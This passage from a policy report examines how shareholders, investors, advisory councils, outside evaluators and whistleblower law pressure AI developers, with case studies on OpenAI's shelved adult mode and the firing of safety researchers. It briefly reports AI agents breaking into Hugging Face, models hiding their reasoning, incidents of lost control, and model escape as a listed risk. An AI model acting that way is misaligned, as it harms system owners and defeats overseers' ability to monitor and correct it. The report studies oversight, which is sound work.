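Alphabet does not publish voting results by share class, so this calculation assumes that all Class B holders sided with management. That assumption barely affects the conclusion, because the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold 52.7% of all votes and can defeat any proposal on their own.

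We can use the same assumption to estimate support among outside shareholders. The proposal on AI training data got 1.51 billion votes, which is 12% of the total but 38% of the outside votes. The proposal on misinformation got about 29% of the outside votes. A proposal to give every share one vote got 31% of all votes and about 96% of the outside votes, according to the estimate in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, but Alphabet still has three classes of shares.

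The founders' votes may also keep a proposal from coming back. Alphabet's shareholders have now voted on the training-data proposal twice, so it needed 15% this year to guarantee its return. It fell short because the percentage includes the insiders' votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* says the proposal got enough votes to return, but under Rule 14a-8 Alphabet could leave it out of its 2027 proxy statement.

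### When losing still helps

A large minority vote has more influence at a company whose managers need outside shareholders' support. When 37.5% of Apple's votes went against management's advice, some of the biggest funds must have voted that way, because small campaigners own far less than that. Another 13 percentage points would have produced a majority. The directors also had to consider that the same funds would vote on whether to re-elect them.

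In the model described earlier, such a vote can raise L, the company's expected loss from ignoring its critics. How much L rises depends on whether investors would act on their dissatisfaction. John Hennessy, an Alphabet director since 2004, won re-election with 85% of the vote but only about 54% of the outside votes. At a company with ordinary shares, he might have worried about the following year's election, but at Alphabet his re-election depends only on Page and Brin.

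The founders still care about the share price, since much of their wealth is in Alphabet shares. A vote in which 38% of outside shareholders express concern about AI might persuade some of them to sell. But investors have had plenty of other reasons to trade Alphabet's shares recently, so its executives would find it hard to detect the vote's effect.

### Investors in private companies

A private company holds no public annual meeting, and its shareholders cannot use Rule 14a-8 to file proposals. But it usually has only a few large investors, who can speak to the chief executive directly. They have the most influence when the company needs new funding, as AI developers do every year or two, because they can attach conditions to it.

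OpenAI's investors have influenced the company effectively by attaching conditions to their funding. In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. The sum could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year into a more conventional company, in which investors would own ordinary shares. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. Few safety boards could make $20 billion of funding depend on whether a company follows their advice.

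But the investors wanted a better claim on the profits, and safety was not one of their reasons. They had also sided with commercial interests in November 2023, when they pressed for Sam Altman's return. Investors could in principle withhold money until a developer follows its safety board's advice, but there is no well-documented case of a large investor doing so. Some may have tried in private talks, which leave few traces.

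An investor that is also a supplier has another source of influence. After Anthropic's listing, Amazon and Alphabet hold about two-thirds of its non-voting shares, worth roughly $308 billion at the offer price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). They can't vote these shares on ordinary matters. But Anthropic has promised to pay partners, including both companies, nearly $900 billion for computing power, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). It can't train its models without that capacity. Both companies earn more from these contracts when Anthropic trains and runs more models, so they have an interest in its growth.

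### What a stock market listing changes

As of early December 2026, two of the three best-known American AI developers that started out private have listed their shares. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, listed on 12 June. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each and has traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI is still private and may list as early as 2027.

A listed company has to disclose far more than a private one. It must publish quarterly accounts, describe the main risks to its business and report important events within days. Anthropic, for example, warns investors in its prospectus that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, as NDTV Profit notes. No rule requires a company to publish what its safety board recommends, but it must not mislead investors about risks that matter to them.

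That duty makes lawsuits possible. Suppose a company assures investors that its safeguards are strong, although its safety board has written in a private memo that they are weak. If a model then causes a disaster and the share price collapses, investors can sue, and the memo would help their case, just as it would help an injured customer's. A careful company would reduce this risk by fixing the safeguards or no longer making the assurance, but some companies might instead ask the board to put less in writing.

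Listing also makes it easier to sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting its public purpose. Delaware law allows such lawsuits at public benefit corporations, but the shareholders who bring one normally need to own 2% of the shares, which would be worth $30 billion at Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion. If the company is listed, $2 million of shares is enough. Investors would probably still lose most of these cases, because courts give a lot of latitude to directors who were well informed and had nothing personal to gain.

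Voting has the least effect on these companies. The founders' 50.1% of the general votes at Anthropic also applies to shareholder proposals, according to Reuters. Each founder has one vote on how to use the special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority of the seven founders decides, an investor needs to convince four of them to pass a proposal, even if every other shareholder supports it. Rule 14a-8 also requires shareholders to hold their shares for at least a year before filing a proposal, so someone who first bought shares at the listing can't file one under the rule until November 2027. The SEC may have abolished the rule by then.

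SpaceX gives its investors even less power. Before the listing, Musk had 42.5% of the equity and 83.8% of the votes, according to The Standard's *SpaceX IPO gives Musk sweeping power and curbs shareholder rights*. The company incorporated in Texas, where the law lets it restrict shareholder proposals and many kinds of lawsuit. Reports based on a draft of its prospectus, such as cash.ch's *Wie das SpaceX-IPO Musk die absolute Kontrolle sichert*, said that investors would need $1 million of shares or 3% of the company to file a proposal. In *More Cos. Will Copy SpaceX's Shareholder Proposal Opt-Out*, Manesh (2026) writes that SpaceX has opted out of shareholder proposals and predicts that more companies will do the same.

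SpaceX also sends many disputes to private arbitration and forbids investors to sue as a group, and small investors can rarely afford to sue alone. Lawyers expect investors to challenge the ban, which no court has tested, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*. If the ban stands, xAI's critics will lose the kind of pressure that led Alphabet to create its risk committee.

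### Caution or growth?

Some investors see safety failures as a financial risk. A model that helps criminals break into a bank could expose its developer to lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. Andrea Ranger of Trillium Asset Management, which led the climate proposal at Alphabet, told Insurance Journal that shareholders wanted to preserve both the companies' climate goals and their leadership in AI. Investors like her argue that caution protects profits, which is more likely to persuade other shareholders than an ethical argument.

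Funds that own shares across the whole market have a further reason for caution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model early would add $10 billion to its developer's value and cost other listed companies $15 billion in cyberattacks. A fund with 2% of every company would gain $200 million and lose $300 million, so it should want the developer to wait. The developer's founders, who own little of the other companies, should want to go ahead. This partly fills a gap in the earlier model, which left out harm to strangers. But the fund still has no financial reason to care about people whose losses don't affect share prices.

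Fund managers may not act on this reasoning, because clients compare their returns with the market's. Ann Lipton, a law professor, told The Standard that a manager who didn't own SpaceX would look bad if its shares soared. A company that knows such managers will buy its shares on almost any terms has little reason to offer better ones.

The evidence so far suggests that shareholders mostly push for growth rather than safety. Large investors have used their money to get a more profitable structure at OpenAI, while shareholder proposals on AI at listed companies lose by wide margins. Alphabet's spending on data centres and other long-term assets rose 74% in 2025, to $91.4 billion, and its outside shareholders showed far more interest in equal voting rights than in any AI risk. ChatGPT's adult mode may be an exception, since some investors reportedly had doubts about it before OpenAI shelved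 it.

Anthropic's listing suggests that investors will at least tolerate caution. They paid more than the $70 to $78 a share it first asked, even though the company had warned them that safety might cost them money. They may have believed the warning and bought anyway, or they may have assumed that Anthropic would never give up much profit. The first delay that costs the company several billion dollars will be a better test. Even if that delay angers shareholders, they can't outvote the founders, so they can't force Anthropic to hurry, just as they can't force it to be careful.

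## Which pressure made OpenAI shelve ChatGPT's adult mode?

In January 2026 OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which can only advise, objected unanimously to a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. In late March OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. The council's objection may have contributed to the decision, but employees and investors had objected too, and engineers were struggling to make the feature safe. Families were also suing the company over users' deaths, and OpenAI dropped other projects the same week it shelved adult mode.

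### From the promise to the halt

OpenAI first banned erotica in late 2021. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, traces the ban partly to AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on OpenAI's technology. The game sometimes steered players into violent sexual scenes they had not asked for. In 2024 some employees and executives proposed allowing racier material, but others replied that the company was already struggling to protect users' mental health, and the proposal went no further.

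Sam Altman revived adult mode in October 2025. Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, he wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults". He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

Sam Altman had planned to launch adult mode in December, but that month he declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told teams to concentrate on the core product. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, moved the target to the first quarter of 2026. Divya (2025) reported in *OpenAI May Roll Out ChatGPT Adult Mode In 2026* that the company would launch the mode only once it could reliably determine users' ages.

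OpenAI told council members that it was going ahead with adult mode despite their strong reservations, and they were furious when they met its representatives in January. They warned that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to reach it. Some ChatGPT users had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and one member said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

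In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again, this time without a new date. Its spokesperson said other improvements were a higher priority for more users and that the company still believed in "treating adults like adults", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*.

The Wall Street Journal published its account of the January meeting in mid-March. At that point OpenAI still hoped to launch in about a month, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*. But by 26 March it had put the plan on hold indefinitely. The Financial Times broke the news, and The Star ran a report by the news agency AFP, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

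### Did bad publicity cause the March delay?

The Journal's account of the meeting appeared after the March delay, so it can't have caused the delay. But the council's opposition was already public by then, because the Journal had reported on 10 February that council members opposed adult mode and had urged OpenAI to reconsider. The passage is easy to miss because the article, which Mint reprinted as *OpenAI executive who opposed ‘adult mode’ fired for sexual discrimination*, is mostly about the executive.

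Ryan Beiermeister led the team that wrote the rules for using OpenAI's products. She had told colleagues that adult mode would harm users and that the company could not adequately keep it away from teenagers. OpenAI fired her in early January, after a leave of absence, and told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She calls the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI says her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

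The story brought OpenAI some criticism. A day later, the campaign group Demand Progress responded to the dismissal by arguing for state AI laws in *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026). But the council's view seems to have attracted little attention until March, when several publications reported it as news.

Publicity could have contributed more to the indefinite halt, which came less than two weeks after the "sexy suicide coach" remark became public. But Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* (2026) says that people inside the company were already debating whether to scrap the feature entirely when OpenAI announced the earlier delay, before the remark came out.

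### Two technical problems

OpenAI planned to keep children out of adult mode using software that estimates whether people are over 18 from how they use ChatGPT, rather than relying on identity documents. At one point the software classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so about 12 million could have passed as adults.

Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* cites the Financial Times as putting the error rate at more than 10%, which is consistent with the Journal's 12%. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes this as the software getting one in ten users wrong. That would be a different measure, because it would include adults whom the software mistook for children.

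Far fewer than 12 million children would have used the feature, since OpenAI was expected to offer it only to paying subscribers who switched it on. But if even 1% of the 12 million had subscribed and switched it on, 120,000 children would have had access to erotica.

OpenAI could have let fewer children through by treating every user whose age was in doubt as a minor. But adults were already complaining that ChatGPT classified them as teenagers, and a stricter setting would have annoyed more of them. The company said its age-checking software performed about as well as the rest of the industry's and no such system would ever be foolproof.

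The second problem was that OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. When the engineers trained the models on data that included sexual material, the models also wrote scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. OpenAI had seen a similar problem with AI Dungeon five years earlier.

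These faults explain the March delay well. In December, before the council's angry meeting, OpenAI had made age checks a condition of the launch, and the checks weren't good enough. The faults explain the indefinite halt less well, because a company that badly wants a product normally keeps working on it.

### Employees, investors and lawsuits

Some employees asked how erotica fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Internal documents listed risks such as compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content and less time for offline relationships. One senior employee left over the issue and told the Financial Times that "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family".

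Others worried that a ban on erotica for adults rested on the same reasoning people had once used to ban LGBT content. There is no report of a large group threatening to leave, so OpenAI probably did not fear losing many staff over adult mode. But employees' objections had helped stop similar ideas in 2024, when the company had no council.

Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", according to two people who spoke to the Financial Times. The Next Web thinks this objection may have been decisive, which is plausible. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* puts OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion, so erotica would have had to sell extremely well to matter. Investors had also just seen Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, make fake sexual images of real people, including children.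 The scandal led some regions to ban Grok and forced xAI to change it, according to Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*.

Nobody has said publicly which OpenAI investors objected to adult mode, when they first objected, or whether any of them made funding depend on the company's decision.

The lawsuits were another reason for concern. OpenAI faced at least eight claims that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. In one, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, alleges that the chatbot discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. The week it shelved adult mode, OpenAI told investors that such lawsuits were among the top risks to its business.

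The council's advice may have had the most influence by adding to the risk of lawsuits, because a bereaved family's lawyers could have cited the "suicide coach" warning in court. But there is no published account of OpenAI's executives or lawyers reasoning this way.

### The same week as Sora

OpenAI also closed Sora, its video-generating app, that week. The closure ended a partnership with Disney, which had planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI wanted to drop what it called "side quests" and focus on tools for coding and office work, including a "super app" built around ChatGPT.

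Sora used a lot of computing power relative to its revenue, so OpenAI had a stronger reason to close it than to drop a text feature. Still, OpenAI was willing to give up a released product and a billion-dollar partner for the sake of focus, so it might well have dropped the unreleased adult mode even if its advisers had not objected.

### What changed between January and March?

When OpenAI decided in January to go ahead, it already knew about the council's objection, some employees' doubts and the danger to vulnerable users. None of these alone can explain why it changed its mind in March, although objections can wear executives down over time. The retreat from side projects and the publicity about the January meeting came after the decision to go ahead, and the investors' doubts may have too.

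In their summaries of the Financial Times report, AFP and Akash Sriram of Reuters name only employees and investors as objectors, not the council. The Next Web and The Decoder also list the council, but their details about it match the Journal's earlier article. Readers of those two outlets' headlines could easily conclude that the Financial Times had found the council to be a cause of the halt.

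OpenAI's own explanation is stronger evidence that the council had influence. The company said it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, because there was not yet enough "empirical evidence". Emotional dependence was one of the council's two main warnings. OpenAI may have been persuaded by its advisers, or it may have wanted a respectable reason to drop a product it no longer wanted. Schelling advised leaving an opponent an excuse for conceding, but OpenAI seems to have found its own.

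Most likely, technical faults delayed the feature, and then investors' doubts and the company's retreat from side projects led OpenAI to shelve it. The council gave the feature's opponents inside the company good arguments, and its leaked warning made a launch look riskier. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have launched the feature without the council, but the other reasons look like enough to explain the decision.

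### The price of complying

The compliance model compares what a company would lose by following a board's advice with what it can expect to lose by ignoring it. In January, OpenAI stood to lose a fair amount by following the advice. Altman had publicly promised the feature three months earlier and suggested it would increase growth and revenue. Google was catching up, and xAI had found that looser limits on sexual content kept users engaged.

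By contrast, OpenAI seemed to have little to lose by ignoring the council. The council was three months old, presumably few users had chosen ChatGPT because of it, and no member is known to have threatened to resign. A company that cared only about money would therefore have gone ahead, as OpenAI said it would.

By late March OpenAI had little to lose by complying. It had no finished product to withdraw, investors doubted that the feature would earn much, and the engineers had other work to do. The company also conceded less than the council might have wanted, because it only put the feature on hold and could bring it back later. Sora closed in the same week, so Altman could present the decision as a change of strategy, which made breaking his promise less embarrassing.

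OpenAI may have expected lawsuits and damage to its reputation to cost it more than adult mode would earn. In that case, it would have shelved the feature without any pressure from the council, so the halt is weak evidence that the council could make the company give up something it still wanted.

OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon offers a rough comparison. Tom's Guide reports that a senior executive left in protest and that the public disapproved of the agreement, but OpenAI kept it. The council had no known part in that dispute, and a signed contract is harder to abandon than an unreleased feature. But the deal OpenAI kept despite the protests was also worth more to the company than erotica was.

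A safety board would find it even harder to hold back a company's main model. Investors helped the opponents of adult mode because they saw little money in it, but many of the same investors would want the company to release a model that could bring in billions of dollars. The board would then have to overcome their pressure as well as the company's own wishes.

### The council and the feature since March

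No council member appears to have resigned publicly over adult mode. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists the eight people OpenAI originally appointed, and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* still described the council as a group of eight in mid-March. By June, OpenAI's own page listed only six. Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford were missing, and there seems to be no public explanation. They may have left for reasons unrelated to erotica, and if either left in protest, a silent departure put no public pressure on OpenAI.

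Adult mode has not returned either. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the feature had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotica. There was no report of a launch by early December.

The council has therefore had the outcome it wanted for more than eight months, but OpenAI can still revive the feature without the members' consent. If age prediction improves and a competitor starts making serious money from erotica, complying with the council's wishes will become expensive again, and the members may have to decide whether they would resign over it.

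## How do companies weaken these pressures, and which rules protect them?

A company usually writes the rules of its safety board, so it can weaken these pressures before anyone applies them. It can bind the members to secrecy, show them a product too late, dismiss them, or appoint people who won't object. Founding rules can guard against each of these tactics, and companies have tried most of these rules at least once. Members have the best chance of securing such rules before they join, when the company still wants to associate itself with their names and they lose little by declining.

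### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI is the clearest example of a company using money to discourage criticism, though the case involved employees, not advisers. Until May 2024, its exit papers included a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Staff who refused to sign could lose their vested shares, which they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who wanted to be free to warn the public about AI, refused to sign. This put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

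The news site Vox published the terms that month. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then found his signature on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. Within days OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard papers, released most former employees from the ones they had signed, and promised not to cancel vested shares. Bad publicity brought about these changes, since the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

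Even if OpenAI never took any shares, as Altman said, the threat gave everyone who was leaving a reason to keep quiet. The agreement also forbade people to mention it, so outsiders could not tell whether a silent former employee was content or had signed away the right to complain.

Other laboratories had used such terms too. In July 2024 a co-founder of Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained them, and said the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

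Much less is public about the terms that laboratories use now, and anyone who has signed a strict agreement is unlikely to say so. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* treats restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as a continuing problem, though it refers only to their "alleged use".

Safety board members seldom hold shares, but a company can still make their fees or reappointment depend on staying quiet. A charter can forbid any payment that depends on a member's silence.

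### The right to publish and the duty to reply

The usual protection against secrecy is a right to publish. DeepMind's health panel had one, as do Meta's Oversight Board and METR at Anthropic. OpenAI agreed to a version of this right in November 2026, when it signed contracts with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions.

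Apollo's terms are stricter about conversations with employees. Apollo can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. This is a useful safeguard because readers then at least know to ask about it.

A contractual right to publish suits a board without legal power because its members can publish without having to make the company do anything. They need the contract only as a defence if the company sues them.

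The company can still defeat the right by classing almost everything as confidential. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of what METR could share from an earlier trial of OpenAI's safety systems, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. A short list of permitted redactions helps. It also helps if both sides choose an arbitrator in advance, because otherwise the company decides what the list means.

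A duty to respond stops a company from leaving published advice unanswered. Meta has accepted this duty and replies on time, but it has left some recommendations under assessment for a year. A charter could close this gap by counting a recommendation as refused if, by the deadline, the company has not accepted it and set a date for acting on it. No AI company is known to have tried this. The rule would not make the company accept more advice, but it would give journalists a refusal to report on a known day, which an open-ended assessment does not.

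### Late and partial information

A board that learns of a product two days before its announcement can do little more than complain. Axon had promised to consult its board before a decision like the school drone, but gave it only about 48 hours' notice. Axon hadn't said what would happen if it broke that promise.

A stronger rule would set a minimum period, such as 30 days, and require the company to state in any announcement whether its safety board had reviewed the product. An executive could still skip the review, but the company would have to disclose that in the announcement. The period should start with a visible event, such as the first test with outside customers, because a company can always claim that a product is too early in development to discuss.

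Advance notice helps less if management controls everything the board sees. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. This account comes from a letter by twenty House Democrats, who cite the New York Times, as reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). A safety board would have wanted to hear from those two employees directly, but management had little reason to introduce them.

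Anthropic and OpenAI have tried different rules on access to staff, though for outside assessors rather than safety boards. Anthropic tells its employees to share information with METR unless it falls into a listed category, such as model design. OpenAI lets Apollo talk freely only to employees it has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to an NPR report carried by Head Topics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages.

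OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that there are no standards yet for such arrangements, which it expects to deepen. Those are fair points about a trial that began in November. But an employee with a serious worry is the least likely to be on management's list, and under these terms she can't discuss her worry in depth with Apollo without the company finding out.

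### Three dismissals at OpenAI

By then OpenAI's staff had a reason to be careful about talking to outsiders. In September 2026 the company's security team asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The team was looking for the source of a press report about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, which reportedly revealed less of its reasoning than earlier models. According to Hindustan Times, investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, as the suspected leaker and asked to see the three researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set those chats to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

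METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

Wang says that in her case OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email as its reason. By her account, she had needed the access for her work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

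OpenAI says all three fired researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report by NPR, the company also says they did so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not an approved tool, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings. In the statement quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

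The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak. OpenAI has not said publicly what information they allegedly mishandled, so outsiders can't tell who is right, just as they can't with Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal. Both sides may be partly right, because an employer can single out a troublesome employee for breaking a rule that many of her colleagues also break.

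OpenAI's motive matters less to how other employees are affected. If they don't know which conversation led to Korbak losing his job, it is safest for them to avoid METR altogether. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outside groups. He has a stake in the dispute, but that fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had an excellent case against him.

In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the researchers asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz points out that the company would have said this whether or not it was sincere. The agreement is not a costly signal in Spence's sense, because it doesn't commit OpenAI to anything a less sincere company would avoid.

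The House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, asked Altman on 29 October to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups, and wanted answers by 13 November.

A safety board's charter can give it the right to interview any employee, but employees won't talk if they think it might get them fired. To reassure them, the company would have to state in writing that telling the board something is never a breach of confidentiality. It could then discipline an employee for leaking to a newspaper, but not for answering the board's questions.

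### What whistleblower law adds

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, bars companies that train AI models with extraordinary amounts of computing power from retaliating against employees who make certain reports. Any employee may report a violation of the law, including a false statement by a large developer about catastrophic risk. Only employees whose jobs involve dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents may also report a "specific and substantial danger" that breaks no law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

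The danger must also come from a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the incident must be of a listed type, such as help with a biological weapon, a crime the AI commits without human oversight, or a model's escape from control. An OpenAI employee who warned that ChatGPT's adult mode would drive isolated users to suicide would not qualify under this provision, even if many users died, because the deaths would be separate incidents and not of a listed type. By contrast, New York's ordinary whistleblower law covers a significant danger to even one person.

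SB 53 also limits whom an employee can tell. The text published by FindLaw lists the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues in the protected group with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Outside safety boards, METR and the press are not on the list. An internal committee of employees might qualify if the company gives its members authority to investigate, which would give it a legal advantage over an outside board on this point.

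An employee who sues must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can intervene before the case is over, and it must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to do so.

This could matter in a dispute like the one at OpenAI. Balesni says he discussed his proposal to keep models' reasoning visible with a senior executive and a member of the board of directors. If those discussions counted as reporting a catastrophic danger, OpenAI might have to produce its evidence in court. His conversations with Greenblatt would not count as such a report.

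California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a developer with over $500 million in revenue, though an employee can also win damages. LawAI worried that the state's attorney general had no clear mandate to act on a warning if no law had been broken. But the attorney general has since shown some willingness to bring AI cases, suing OpenAI in November 2026 over what the office described as 80 incidents of lost control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

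SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reports of catastrophic danger. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. The company could also share them with its safety board, but the law doesn't require that.

No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan sponsors. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, without California's threshold of 50 casualties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, and it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower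 Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The House version had not reached a committee's line-by-line review by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought in August that the amendment gave the protections their best chance of a vote. Anthropic's draft bill would also protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Any proposal not passed before this Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next one.

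These whistleblower rules offer little to members of an outside advisory board. SB 53 protects only employees, though LawAI notes that some other whistleblower laws also cover contractors and board members. According to Legal 500, the federal bill would cover independent contractors, so an adviser with a paid consulting contract would have a reasonable claim to protection, but an unpaid adviser might not. Reinstatement would also do little for an adviser who attended only four meetings a year.

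An adviser who believes a company is misleading its investors can report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose rules forbid anyone from obstructing such a report. But whistleblower laws mainly protect reports made to the authorities or within the company. A safety board's influence depends largely on speaking to the public, and its members have to rely on their contract for protection when they do.

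### Terms, money and the power to close a board

Yoshino and Lemos, the two members of Meta's Oversight Board who reported its 75% adoption figure, published a list of conditions for AI companies in July 2026. They want an oversight body to have, at a minimum:

- funding that the company can't take back
- fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause
- members from around the world
- published decisions with reasons
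- a defined remit that can adapt as the company's problems change, and a duty to act on it
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public response from the company to both.

Yoshino and Lemos also want the body to control its own membership and to apply standards that the company can't change for convenience, such as international human rights law. They report a related criticism by their colleague Suzanne Nossel of Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. She objects that nothing enforces the constitution and that it doesn't recognise the rights of Claude's users. A safety board without legal power could partly address the lack of enforcement by announcing that the company had broken its own published rules.

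Yoshino and Lemos naturally favor a model they are part of. Some items on their list apply only if the company will accept binding decisions, but most would also help a board that can only advise.

A rule that members can be removed only for cause lets a company dismiss them for misconduct but not for unwelcome opinions. Meta's board has such a rule. But if a breach of confidentiality is a cause, and the company alone judges whether one has happened, it can remove a critic much as OpenAI removed its researchers, and outsiders will again be unable to tell whether the removal was justified. A retired judge or another neutral person should decide whether a member has committed misconduct.

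Fixed terms give little protection if the company can close the whole board, as Axon, Google and Twitter did. An advisory board can hardly forbid its own closure, but it can make closure awkward. Alex Turner's plan for Google would have required notice of a closure and the release of any unresolved findings. A charter could also give the board the right to publish a final report, so that the company couldn't avoid a damaging report by closing the board the week before. DeepMind's health panel might have used that right to tell the public whether Google had answered its questions about monopoly power.

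Meta has committed money to its board in advance, which protects the board until the money runs out. Regular payments could extend that protection. For example, if a board costs $2 million a year, the company could put $6 million into a trust at the start and add $2 million at the end of each year. If the company then stops paying because of a harsh report, the board still has enough for at least two more years, and by then the executives it offended may have left. But funding doesn't require the company to hand over documents, and without inside information the board can publish only its opinions.

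### Who chooses the members

A company can obey every rule on terms and removal and still end up with an agreeable board if it chooses who fills the vacancies. On a board of nine members with staggered three-year terms, three seats come up each year, so the company will have chosen three members after one year and six after two, without dismissing anyone.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust shows one way to limit a company's control over appointments. Anthropic chose the first trustees, but under the arrangement it described in 2023, the trustees elect their successors. Yoshino and Lemos criticise the trustees' terms for lasting only one year. Such short terms would be a serious weakness if Anthropic decided whether to renew them, but they matter less when the other trustees decide.

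When a board chooses its own successors, the first members tend to pick people like themselves, so the company's original choice can shape the board for a long time. Letting outside bodies nominate some members would reduce that influence. For instance, a medical association could choose one member and the company's employees another. Few companies would like that, and none of the leading AI developers appears to have done it for a safety board.

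The rules should also cover resignations. If five of nine members leave in protest and the company can appoint replacements the following week, it recovers much of the trust it lost. The gap stays obvious for longer if the remaining members choose the replacements and the board can't approve anything without a quorum. This raises L in the compliance model.

### Why companies refuse

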